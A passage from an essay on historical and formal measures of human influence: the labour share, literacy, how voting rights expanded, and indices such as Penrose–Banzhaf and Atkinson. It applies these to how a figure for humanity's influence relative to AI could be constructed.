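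Part of the recent fall may be due to accounting. According to the Hindustan Times article, many American firms now pass their profits directly to their owners for tax purposes. The Commerce Department records this income as profit, even when it is really a law firm or hedge fund partner's pay for work. Elise Gould, an economist quoted in the article, thinks this explains only some of the decline and puts more weight on workers' loss of bargaining power.

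### What the labour share misses

Even when labour's share was stable, it was a poor guide to how influence was distributed. Congress outlawed segregation in employment and public places in 1964 and protected Black citizens' voting rights in 1965. Labour's share stayed within its usual range of 61–65% before and after. (The official series starts too late to show whether women's enfranchisement in 1920 made any difference.)

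Labour's share of income shows how income divides between work and ownership, but not how it divides among workers. It counts a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's together as labour income. Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, of which owners receive $40, white workers $45 and Black workers $15. Employers then have to open skilled jobs to everyone, and white workers' income falls to $35 while Black workers' income rises to $25. Black workers have gained two-thirds more influence over production, and employers may have lost a supply of cheap labour, but labour's share is still 60%.

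It can also fall when humans as a whole lose nothing. Before-tax corporate profits in the United States reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in late 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. People own those corporations, directly or through pension funds and other institutions, so the money moved from workers to owners. Some people are both, though share ownership is much more concentrated than employment.

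Labour's share of income could still be useful as a warning, because it would presumably fall a long way if AI replaced most workers. Karabarbounis told the Wall Street Journal that AI could already be contributing to the decline, because it can do some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. But the American share began to drop in the 1970s, long before AI could do such work, and economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large firms. A further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause, or that anyone other than human owners had gained.

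As an indicator, consumer spending has the same weakness. It could remain at 70% of American GDP while rich households accounted for a growing share of that spending.

### Who could read, write and publish?

Income also affects who makes culture, since books, newspapers and films cost money to produce. But for most of history, illiteracy was a more basic barrier. About 12% of the world's adults could read and write in 1820, and about 21% could in 1900. For 1950, long-run historical estimates give about 36%, while a survey that UNESCO published in 1957 put the share at roughly 56%. Today it is about 88%.

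The estimates differ because governments and historians use different tests. Some censuses asked people whether they could read, and for earlier periods historians often count the brides and grooms who signed the marriage register. Someone who could sign might be unable to write a letter, let alone a pamphlet. On either figure for 1950, the median adult became literate in the middle decades of the twentieth century, about when the median adult gained the legal right to vote.

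Even when most people could read and write, few had a large audience, because a small number of families and governments chose most of what people read and watched. In 2003 the economist Simeon Djankov and his colleagues published a study of who owned the largest newspapers and television stations in 97 countries. In the average country, families controlled 57% of the newspapers and the state controlled 29%. For television, the state controlled 60% and families 34%. About 4% of the media companies had no dominant owner.

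Social media has since given several billion people a cheap way to publish. But most posts reach few readers, and a small number of companies design the systems that determine which posts spread. The ability to publish is now shared much more equally than readers' attention, and the number of people with accounts measures only how many can publish.

### Influence without writing

People also influence culture by choosing which songs, customs and beliefs to keep. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as separate from deliberately producing culture. It requires no schooling, so an illiterate farmer could repeat a story, change it or stop telling it. Languages changed in the same way for thousands of years, mainly through the speech of people who couldn't read.

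This influence sometimes limited rulers' power to change habits by decree. In 1793 the French revolutionary government replaced the seven-day week with a ten-day one, which abolished Sunday and left workers fewer days of rest. Many peasants kept resting and worshipping on Sundays. Napoleon restored the old calendar in 1806, partly because of his agreement with the Catholic Church. The new calendar was also easier to abandon because much of the country ignored it.

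It is hard to say how equally people shared cultural influence. A priest or a schoolteacher could pass on beliefs to hundreds of people, while a labourer might reach only family and neighbours. Authorities could also punish people who refused to conform, as governments in North America did when boarding schools forbade Indigenous children to speak their own languages. And since culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, a villager who repeats a creed may reflect the influence of whoever taught it. No historical data series separates these cases, so literacy and media ownership are easier to use as indicators, even though they miss most of what illiterate people contributed.

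Enslaved African Americans had no vote and almost no income, and many southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. Their spirituals and work songs still helped create gospel, blues and jazz, and through these much of the world's popular music. When companies began to record that music in the twentieth century, the companies' mostly white owners decided which performers to record and kept most of the profits.

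## What influence did people have without a vote?

Rulers sometimes had to take notice of people who could not vote, because they needed those people's taxes, military service or work. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit influence and suspect that it has mattered more than voting. If so, the median person of 1800 had more influence than the suffrage figures suggest. But rulers could also take taxes, soldiers and work by force, and a labour shortage could raise wages in one country and lead to serfdom in another.

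### Taxes and strikes

The best-known version of the argument is the sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), which compares the makers of European states to people running protection rackets. Rulers took money and men from the population to fight their rivals. Where people resisted hard enough to endanger that supply, rulers made concessions such as legal rights, courts of appeal or an assembly.

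The political scientist Margaret Levi explained the tax side of this bargain in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). A king can send soldiers to search every barn, but soldiers cost money and villagers hide their grain. He collects more if most people pay without a search. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but the king still punishes anyone he catches cheating. They pay because they believe that he will keep his promises and that their neighbours are paying too. To maintain that belief, he may have to let an assembly approve new taxes.

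In 1297, Edward I of England needed money for a war against France. His barons came close to revolt, and he agreed not to levy certain new taxes without the consent of the realm, which in practice meant lords, knights and merchants. Unfree peasants also helped pay for the war but had no part in the negotiation. A king's need for taxes gave the most influence to people whose wealth he could not easily tax without their help, and the median person was rarely one of them.

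Workers had more leverage once they could stop production together. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected votes for all men, and the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within about a week, parliament passed a reform that multiplied the number of voters more than tenfold. But the reform gave some richer and better-educated men two or three votes each, and a general strike in 1902 failed to win equal votes.

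### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state as an example because a government that relies on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book about Arab governments. Luciani applied it to states that get more than 40% of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources.

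Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on merchants for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 the merchants were strong enough to set up an elected council, although the ruler dissolved it within months. After oil exports began in 1946, according to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the merchants gave up most of their role in politics while the rulers helped them grow rich. But the loss of leverage was not complete, since Kuwait gained an elected parliament in 1963, when oil already paid for nearly everything.

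The statistical evidence is divided on whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those exporting more oil were less democratic than otherwise similar ones. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Oil may help an autocrat stay in power without doing much harm to an established democracy. Norway, for example, had an elected parliament long before it found oil and still has one.

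### Why give people the vote instead of money?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why an elite that fears a revolt may not be able to prevent it with temporary payments. The poor know that the payments will stop when the elite feels safe again. If they have the vote, they can set taxes themselves every year, even when there is no unrest.

In their model, a revolution is possible only in some years, perhaps because of a bad harvest or a lost war. Each year has a probability *q* of being one of them. In such a year, the elite can pay transfers to the poor, extend the vote or do neither, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. If they revolt, they always succeed, but the revolution destroys part of the economy and leaves the rich with nothing.

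Suppose a poor person earns *y*, the average income is *Y*, and *t* is the highest tax the state can collect before people move their work out of its reach. The poor make up a share λ of the population, a share μ of the economy survives a revolution, and β is the value people put on next year's income relative to this year's. Converted into a steady annual income, a poor person expects:

- from revolution: μ*Y*/λ
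- from the vote: *y* + *t*(*Y* − *y*)
- from transfers in dangerous years only: *y* + *t*(*Y* − *y*)[1 − β(1 − *q*)]

The part in square brackets is the value of an unreliable promise. It is the full transfer the poor receive now, minus what they lose in future years when the elite will feel safe enough to pay nothing.

Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 each, while the rich earn 300 each, so the average income is 100. The maximum tax rate is 40%, half the economy survives a revolution, and β is 0.9.

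| What happens | Poor person's income if danger is rare (*q* = 0.1) | Poor person's income if danger is common (*q* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| The elite never pays | 50 | 50 |
| The elite pays in dangerous years | 53.8 | 64.6 |
| The poor revolt | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| The poor get the vote | 70 | 70 |

Giving the poor the vote costs each rich person 80 a year, so the elite would much prefer to make occasional transfers. If danger is common, transfers are worth more to the poor than a revolution, and the elite keeps its monopoly on voting. If danger is rare, the poor would revolt despite the transfers, and the elite can prevent this only by giving them the vote.

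This implies that poor people who can often threaten the elite are less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while Britain and France extended the vote.

The argument depends on the vote being harder to take away than a subsidy. The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, because people are harder to exclude once they have parties. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them. The southern American states later took the vote from Black men. The model also treats the poor as one player, so it leaves out labourers who would gain from a revolution but fear being shot if they act first.

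### Did elites extend the vote because they were afraid?

British politicians talked about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that he aimed ["to prevent the necessity of revolution"](). He had reason to worry, since farm workers had burned ricks and smashed threshing machines across southern England the year before. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 also came shortly before the reform of 1867.

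But a politician who wants reform for some other reason can gain votes in Parliament by exaggerating the danger. The reform of 1832 also left out most of the people who had been rioting. It raised the electorate to 813,000, while some 23 million people still could not vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, giving the vote to such a minority has no value as a promise to the poor. They reply that a version of the model with a middle class could produce gradual reforms.

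A better test needs a measure of danger that doesn't depend on politicians' speeches. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries. When a crowd overthrew the king in Paris in 1848, the news could encourage radicals in Copenhagen and alarm the Danish king, even if nothing had changed in Denmark. (He promised reform on 18 March, before any revolution had taken place there.) In simplified form, their equation for Western Europe from 1820 to 1938 is:

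share of men with the vote = 0.93 × (last year's share) + *b* × (revolutionary events abroad) + controls + country effect + period effect + error

The coefficient *b* was about 2, so one more event abroad was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. With an extra event every year, the carry-over from year to year would eventually raise the increase to about 30 points (2 divided by 0.07). Europe did not have revolutions that regularly, so the two-point figure is more useful.

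Aidt and Jensen also tested the timing of major reforms and found that one more revolutionary event raised the odds of a reform that year by 75%. A country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have about a 7% chance.

Revolutions had a stronger effect on reform in countries closer to them, even after allowing for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year. This makes it less likely that liberal ideas caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen calculate that, to account for the whole result, causes they could not observe would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the ones they controlled for, such as income and urbanisation. Their evidence is less clear about how fear of revolution led to reform. A revolution abroad may have frightened the whole elite, or given existing reformers a better argument against their colleagues. Either way,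 people without votes affected the outcome, though in the second case they needed allies inside parliament.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, studied the whole world from the beginning of representative institutions. He concluded from statistics and politicians' own explanations that extensions of the vote to poorer classes were a response to revolutionary threats. Aidt and Jensen point out that his statistical test mostly compares only unrest and reform, which leaves more room for other causes. The two studies have different weaknesses but agree on the main point.

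The German example remains doubtful. Przeworski objects that Germany gave most men the vote at unification in 1871, well before Britain did. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that this vote had little effect, since landlords controlled rural voters and parliament could not appoint ministers. Their description of the German Empire is fair, but it makes their case depend on how much influence the vote gave people, which cannot be determined from the dates in a suffrage dataset. Przeworski also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little, so German workers may not have received much in place of power.

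### Did soldiers earn the vote?

A government that orders men to risk their lives may find it hard to tell them they are unfit to vote. It may also worry about what they'll do with their weapons when they come home. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tried to distinguish these two explanations of why war might expand voting rights. If governments granted the vote in return for service, they would do so during wars and give it to men. If they feared armed veterans, reform would come just after wars and include other democratic changes, such as the end of royal control over ministers.

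They examined 1,371 country-years since 1817 in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended it 47 times.

| Situation | Estimated chance of extending the male vote in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, peace or war | About 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

Conscription alone made no significant difference to whether men got the vote. It mattered only when the conscripts were likely to be fighting, which fits the idea that they were given the vote in return. Ingesson and colleagues also found no link between conscription and votes for women, the wider transition to democracy, or the risk of a coup.

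The 11.9% is based on few cases, since the entire sample had only 47 extensions. Other studies offer less support. *Conquered or Granted?* reports that the size of a country's army never mattered, though a large volunteer army might not put the same pressure on a government as a conscript army. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war was associated with an increase of three or four percentage points in male suffrage, but it did not help predict when major reforms happened.

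Ingesson and colleagues cite Bismarck's grant of the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, just after the Franco-Prussian War, as an example of a reward for military service. The example is weak because the North German Confederation had already used the same franchise in 1867. Canada in 1917 is a better example. Its government badly needed soldiers for an unpopular war, and it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses, men under 21 and Indigenous soldiers whose families at home still couldn't vote.

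Governments could also conscript people without granting them anything similar. During the First World War, France drafted well over 100,000 men in West Africa. The inhabitants of four towns in Senegal already elected a deputy to the French parliament, and he used the need for troops to get their citizenship confirmed in 1916. Men from the villages outside those towns, who had no deputy to bargain for them in Paris, served in the same war and came home as subjects without a vote.

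### Could an elite want reform for its own sake?

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that an elite might widen the vote even when it faces no threat. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving jobs and favours to the voters who might change sides. Most of the elite gets nothing from this, and public works such as sewers don't get built.

Suppose a town has ten voters and £1,000 to spend, and four undecided voters settle every election. A candidate can offer those four £250 each. They prefer the cash to a sewer, which would be worth £120 to each person in town, so the other six voters get nothing. Now suppose the town gives the vote to 90 more people, and 40 of the 100 voters are undecided. Splitting the money among those 40 would give them only £25 each, so a candidate does better by promising the sewer. The six original voters who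 got nothing before would each gain £120, so they would have voted to give more people the vote.

Britain's towns badly needed sewers. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones, so wealthier residents also had reason to pay for clean water. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the new money went on water, drains and paved roads.

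The two theories make different predictions about money for the poor. If the vote was a promise of redistribution, the poor should have received more after 1832, but spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century. Lizzeri and Persico's theory therefore better explains the decades after 1832, when the new voters were mostly middle-class. Redistribution fits the later period that Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise, after workers gained the vote in larger numbers. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40% to 100% between 1870 and 1900. Lizzeri and Persico regard their theory as complementing the explanation based on the threat of revolution.

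Another explanation lies between the two. In what *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* calls collective-action theories, an elite shares the vote when it needs contributions from new voters to pay for a valuable public project. This resembles Levi's tax bargain.

These motives matter for a historical baseline because each implies that voteless people had a different amount of influence before the reform. If an elite extended the vote because of threats, people without a vote already had some power over it. If it needed their money, those with taxable wealth had power, but a landless labourer had very little. If it wanted better drains, voteless people may have had no influence, even though they benefited from both the vote and the drains.

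### Why did women get the vote?

Fear of revolution does little to explain why women got the vote. British suffragettes cut telegraph wires and bombed a house being built for the politician David Lloyd George, but they were not close to overthrowing the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage to changing social values and add that it did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor.

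Przeworski puts more weight on party competition. Once poorer men could vote, parties needed new supporters, and they favoured women's suffrage if they expected to benefit. Teele found that parties reasoned similarly in countries that gave men the vote first. But parties could only make this calculation once the question was on the agenda, and usually women had put it there. DuBois notes in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that, in the great majority of cases, a women's movement had demanded the vote before the reform. Such a movement could influence politicians even though it could not force them to act.

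War could also help women gain rights. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* describes how conflicts brought to power new rulers who had to write new constitutions, which could include those rights. Ingesson and colleagues attribute British women's gaining the vote in 1918 mainly to their part in the war effort. That can't be the whole reason, because the law excluded women under 30, including many who worked in munitions factories.

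### Petitions, flight and foot-dragging

Most people never took part in a revolution or a general strike. They could ask for something, run away, or work badly, but the evidence that these actions changed anything varies a lot.

Almost anyone who could sign or make a mark could join a petition. In 1833 British opponents of slavery sent Parliament petitions with more than a million signatures, many of them women's. Parliament passed an abolition act that summer, but it is hard to say how much the petitions contributed, because tens of thousands of enslaved people had revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and the reform of 1832 had removed many of slavery's defenders from the House of Commons. In 1842 the Chartists, a movement demanding the vote for all men, presented a petition with over three million signatures, and the Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners.

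Running away could work better, because it removed something the ruler needed. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves known as Maroons fought the British from the mountains for decades. In 1739 the governor signed treaties recognising their freedom and land. In return, the Maroons agreed to send back anyone who escaped later, which made flight harder for the people still on the plantations.

Quiet resistance is hard for historians to trace because it works best when nobody notices it. The political scientist James Scott spent about two years in a Malaysian rice village and described what he saw in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Farmers who disliked an official religious tithe under-reported their land and handed over wet or dirty grain. The collectors had to rely on what villagers told them, and they received only a small fraction of what the law required. Poor villagers had much less success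 against combine harvesters, which took away their best-paid seasonal work. Groups of women refused to transplant rice for farmers who hired the machines, but gave in when the farmers threatened to replace them with workers from elsewhere.

David Stasavage applies similar reasoning to whole societies in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020). Many early rulers had no officials who could find out what each family produced, and their people could often move away. Such rulers governed with councils, as among the Huron in North America. Rulers with a strong bureaucracy, as in imperial China, could tax people without asking them. Stasavage found this pattern in descriptions of societies from every inhabited continent, although a correlation can't establish that the rulers' weakness led to the councils. The councils are good evidence that early rulers had to consult somebody, but most consisted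 of elders or heads of households, so they don't show that the median person had a say.

### Indispensable and enslaved

Plantation slavery is the hardest case for the claim that being needed gives people influence. In 1860 the American South had almost four million enslaved people, and the cotton that most of them grew made up more than half of the country's exports. The economy depended heavily on their work, yet they could not vote, leave, refuse an order or stop their children from being sold. Slaveholders treated their dependence on this labour as a reason to tighten control, and Congress helped them in 1850 by passing a harsher law for returning people who escaped to the North.

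Slaveholders needed enslaved workers, but that need did not guarantee the workers' survival. About 390,000 Africans arrived on slave ships in what became the United States, and by 1860 their descendants numbered in the millions. The British Caribbean received about 2.3 million, but only around 670,000 enslaved people were living there when Britain ended slavery in 1834. Work on sugar plantations was deadly, and for most of the eighteenth century a planter could replace any worker by buying another from the next ship.

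In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that a shortage of labour can make people less free. He claimed that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who live off other people's work, but never all three. Suppose a peasant can produce 10 sacks of grain on his own farm and needs 4 to live. If good land is free for anyone to take, no landowner can hire him for less than 10, so the landowner earns nothing. If the law ties the peasant to the estate, the landowner can leave him 4 and keep 6. When land is scarce and people are plentiful, competition for work drives wages down towards 4 anyway, so the landowner does not need the law.

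Russia was Domar's main example. As it conquered the southern steppe in the sixteenth century, peasants could move to new land, and the landowners who served in the tsar's cavalry lost their workforce. The state restricted peasants' right to leave and in 1649 abolished the time limit on recapturing runaways. Peasants were scarce and therefore valuable, so landowners wanted to hold them by force.

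In Domar's account, a shortage of labour gives landowners a motive to impose serfdom, but they also need a government willing and able to stop people leaving. He acknowledged that western Europe was a problem for a purely economic version of his theory, because a great shortage of labour there had ended with peasants becoming freer.

### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347–1351 killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. The English government responded as Domar would expect, ordering workers in 1349 to accept their old wages, and Parliament added penalties in 1351. But landlords were competing for scarce workers, and a villager whose lord enforced the rules could move to one who paid more. Real wages roughly doubled over the following century, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

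In the end, workers gained less from revolt than from the chance to move to another employer. In June 1381 rebels angry about a poll tax entered London, and the young Richard II promised to abolish serfdom. He withdrew the promise within weeks, after the rebels had gone home. This is the problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where a concession made under threat lasts only as long as the threat.

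East of the river Elbe, peasants lost the freedom to move. A Polish law of 1496 allowed only one peasant a year to leave each village, and later laws set a minimum number of days peasants had to work for their lord. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner attributed the difference between east and west to the peasants' strength. Western villages had long experience of acting together against their lords, while many eastern villages were newer and had weaker communal institutions. Other historians give more weight to the profits from exporting grain, or to the east's fewer and weaker towns, which gave peasants fewer places to escape to.

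The comparison is imperfect because Eastern lords tightened their control a century or more after the plague, and historians disagree about how many people it killed in Poland. Still, labour was scarce in both halves of Europe, so scarcity alone can't explain why only one became freer.

### Leaving, refusing and organising

How much a needed person can get depends on how much the employer or ruler loses if that person stops cooperating, and on how well the person can live without that employer or ruler. In Domar's example, the peasant is worth 10 sacks whether or not he is free. He can hold out for all 10 if he can farm elsewhere, but he may have to accept 4 if the alternative is a beating, or less if he is easy to replace. An employer who depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but the workers have bargaining power only if they can leave, refuse or organise.

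This is a problem for any indicator that measures only how much rulers need people. Cotton exports, tax receipts or the number of men in the army would have shown high dependence in societies where the median person had almost no influence. A historian also has to ask whether peasants could move, workers could legally strike, and soldiers had anyone to speak for them. Laws on these questions often survive, but they don't show how many people broke them.

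The American Civil War changed one of these conditions quickly. The Southern economy needed enslaved people as much in 1860 as in 1862, but by 1862 many of them could reach a Union army. About half a million escaped to its lines during the war. The South lost their labour, and the North gained workers and, eventually, about 180,000 Black soldiers. W. E. B. Du Bois later called this movement a general strike. Slavery ended in 1865, and the Constitution barred racial restrictions on voting in 1870. Federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South in 1877, when landowners still needed Black workers as much as before.

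## What does a single figure for human influence hide?

A single figure for humanity's influence would miss the changes in the American South during and after the Civil War, because influence shifted from some people to others. To reflect such changes, a figure has to account for how influence is distributed among people. There are several ways to calculate such a figure, and they can rank the same two societies in opposite orders.

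### The human share

The simplest single figure divides human influence by all influence:

H = human influence / (human influence + AI influence)

If people make 80 of an island's 100 decisions and an automated system makes the other 20, H is 80%. Before AI existed, H was 100% by definition every year in every country, including Switzerland and the Congo Free State, so no discovery about the past could change that figure.

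A ratio also doesn't show whether the total has changed. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control even if AI doesn't gain it. This can happen, for example, when variety increases, a term from the study of control systems for the number of states a system can be in. Suppose a town's planning office can properly review 100 applications a month, and developers start using AI to submit 1,000. The AI has no authority over what gets built, but the officials now control much less of what happens in their town. If their influence falls from 100 units to 40 and nobody gains the other 60, H is 40/(40 + 0), which is still 100%.

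Sienicki and Sienicki also put human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but on theirs a score of 1 means strong effective human influence "under the chosen assessment". They define meaningful agency as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, all through appropriate institutions. A world without AI wouldn't automatically score 1 on a similar test, since a Congolese villager in 1900 had no institution through which to challenge King Leopold's decrees. However, they offer the number as conceptual shorthand and give no rule for combining the villager's agency with the king's.

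They also keep this score separate from the probability that people avoid permanently losing their agency. This distinction is useful because a country under foreign occupation may have very little agency today but a good chance of regaining it.

### One hundred people and 100 units

A hypothetical society of 100 people with 100 units of influence shows what H leaves out. It has one ruler, nine notables (such as landowners and generals) and 90 other people. Everyone within a group has the same amount of influence, so the median person is one of the 90. The last two rows of the table show what could happen to the broad democracy.

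| Society | Ruler or owner | Nine notables | Other 90 people | AI | H | Median person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old order | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Broad democracy | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0.56 |
| AI takes half from everyone | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 0.28 |
| One owner takes 90 units | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.06 |

The move from the old order to democracy multiplies the median person's influence by five, but H stays at 100%. When AI takes half of everyone's influence, H and the median person's influence both halve. When one owner takes 90 units, the median person loses nine-tenths of their influence, but H is again 100%.

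A researcher who followed H would therefore worry about the AI society and see no problem in the owner's society. One who followed the median person would worry much more about the owner's society, where that person has a fifth as much influence as in the AI society. The choice of baseline also matters. The median person in the AI society has half as much influence as in the broad democracy but two and a half times as much as in the old order.

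H also depends on how the researcher classifies AI systems that do exactly what they are told. Suppose the owner exercises 85 of those 90 units through such systems. H is 100% if the researcher treats them as the owner's tools and 15% if she counts their decisions as AI influence. The median person has 0.06 units under either classification.

The median also misses some changes in influence. In the old order, the ruler could take 29 of the notables' 30 units, as some kings did when they broke the power of their nobles. This would greatly change who governs, but the median person would still have 0.11 units and H would still be 100%. Each figure measures something different, and which one an indicator should follow is a separate question.

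### Does one person's gain have to be another's loss?

The invented society always has 100 units of influence, so nobody can gain any unless somebody else loses some. Voting theory offers a way to examine this assumption, because one can calculate how often a single ballot changes the result.

The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed such a measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Both men assumed that everyone else votes at random, with yes and no equally likely. A person's power is then the probability that their vote decides the outcome, which is Dahl's formula applied to a ballot.

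A ruler who decides alone has a power of 1 and nobody else has any, so the total is 1. If three people decide by majority, each one's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Each has a power of 0.5, so the total is 1.5. The total can exceed 1 because two people can be decisive in the same vote. When a proposal passes by two to one, either supporter could have defeated it.

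In a large electorate of N people, a vote decides the result only if all the others split exactly evenly, and the chance of that is about:

√(2/(πN))

Consider a country with a million adults that extends the vote from 50,000 of them to everyone.

| Who can vote | Power of each voter | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 adults | 0.0036 | About 178 |
| All 1,000,000 adults | 0.0008 | About 798 |

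Each of the original voters loses more than three-quarters of their power. Together they lose about 139 units, but the 950,000 new voters gain about 758. On this measure, wider suffrage more than quadruples the population's total influence, while H would be 100% before and after.

A rival measure, proposed by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954, gives a different answer. In their model, voters join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns the group into a majority, and a person's score is the share of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. Every order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the scores always add up to one. In the example, each original voter's score falls from 0.00002 to 0.000001, and the new voters together gain exactly what the original voters lose.

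Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover explained the difference in 1998 by separating two ideas of voting power. The Shapley–Shubik index suits competition for a prize of fixed size, such as a budget that the winning side divides among its members, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure suits influence over whether a proposal passes. A larger share of a budget for one person leaves less for the others, but two people can each have the power to change a result.

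### Do people vote at random?

The total of 798 depends on the assumption that voters behave like independent coin tosses. If a million people voted that way, the yes side would get between 49.9% and 50.1% in about 95% of elections. Real elections are seldom that close. Even a slight lean makes a great difference, because if each voter is 51% likely to vote yes, the chance of an exact tie is practically zero.

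In 2004 Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. If it were true, elections with more voters would have much smaller percentage margins, and the chance of casting a decisive vote would fall in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of voters. They found that the chance is roughly proportional to 1/N. An electorate twenty times as large gives each voter about a twentieth of the chance, so the total across all voters barely changes.

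Suppose the public leans one way or the other in each election, and the yes share is equally likely to be anything between 40% and 60%. One vote among N then has about a 5/N chance of deciding the result, so the total across all voters is about 5 whether 50,000 people vote or a million. If the share could be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance would be exactly 1/N and the total would be 1, as in the Shapley–Shubik index. The Penrose–Banzhaf total grows with the number of voters because that measure assumes they decide independently, with no shared mood, news or party loyalty.

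Supporters of the measure reply that it describes a set of rules, not the opinions of the people who live under them. The sociologist James Coleman, who devised related measures, acknowledged in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) that an analysis of the power given by the rules does not provide a basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input. Someone drafting a constitution may want to ignore current opinion, since the rules will outlast it, but a historian who wants to know how much the new British voters of 1885 influenced Parliament has to consider opinion at the time.

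So the figures don't establish that wider suffrage increased total influence. But they make it hard to treat a fixed total as obvious, because whether the total grows depends on how people's opinions vary together. On all of these assumptions, the median adult's influence in the example rises from zero to a small positive amount.

### Counting inequality in the average

A researcher who wants a single figure can adjust it for inequality. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed such a figure for income, the equally distributed equivalent. It is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual distribution. The more unequal the distribution, the further this amount falls below the average.

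To apply it to influence, let x be each person's influence and n the number of people. The equivalent E is:

E = [(x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

The number ε sets how much inequality matters. If ε is 0, a unit of influence counts the same whoever has it, and E is the ordinary average. If ε is 0.5 and one person has a tenth of another's influence, an extra unit counts about three times as much for the first person as for the second. If ε is 1, it counts ten times as much, and E becomes the geometric mean, which for 100 people is the hundredth root of the product of their amounts.

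In the society where AI takes half from everyone, the ruler has 10 units, each notable 1.67 and each of the others 0.28. With ε at 1:

E = (10 × 1.67⁹ × 0.28⁹⁰)^(1/100) ≈ 0.34

In the owner's society:

E = (90 × 0.56⁹ × 0.056⁹⁰)^(1/100) ≈ 0.07

The AI society scores almost five times as high, although its people have only half as much influence between them. Other values of ε change the comparison:

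| ε | AI takes half from everyone | One owner takes 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

When ε is 0, the owner's society ranks higher, as it does on H. The order reverses once ε reaches a value just below 0.2. Only someone nearly indifferent to inequality between people would therefore prefer the owner's society. For them, a unit of influence counts at most about 1.6 times as much for one person as for another with ten times the influence. Most people who worry about humans losing influence probably care about inequality more than that, but a researcher who reports only H implicitly adopts the indifferent view.

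E also separates into two parts, the average and a deduction for inequality. The AI society has an average of 0.5 and loses about a third of it to inequality, while the owner's society has an average of 1 and loses 93%. If both parts were reported, readers could tell whether humans as a whole had lost influence or whether it had only shifted among them, which they can't tell from E alone.

The right value of ε is a moral judgment, so no historical record can settle it. A more practical problem is that when ε is 1, a single person with no influence reduces E to zero for the whole society. If a researcher measured influence only by the vote, Britain and Russia would both score zero in 1900, because neither let women vote in national elections. The United Nations Development Programme faces the same problem when it adjusts its Human Development Index for inequality using ε = 1. It adds one year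 to everyone's schooling so that people who never went to school don't reduce their country's score to zero. A researcher could similarly give everyone without a vote a small amount of influence for their work or taxes, but the result would then depend heavily on the amount chosen.

### Who has to agree?

One way to describe influence is to ask which groups can settle a decision, rather than to give each person an amount of influence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, takes this approach. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle the matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

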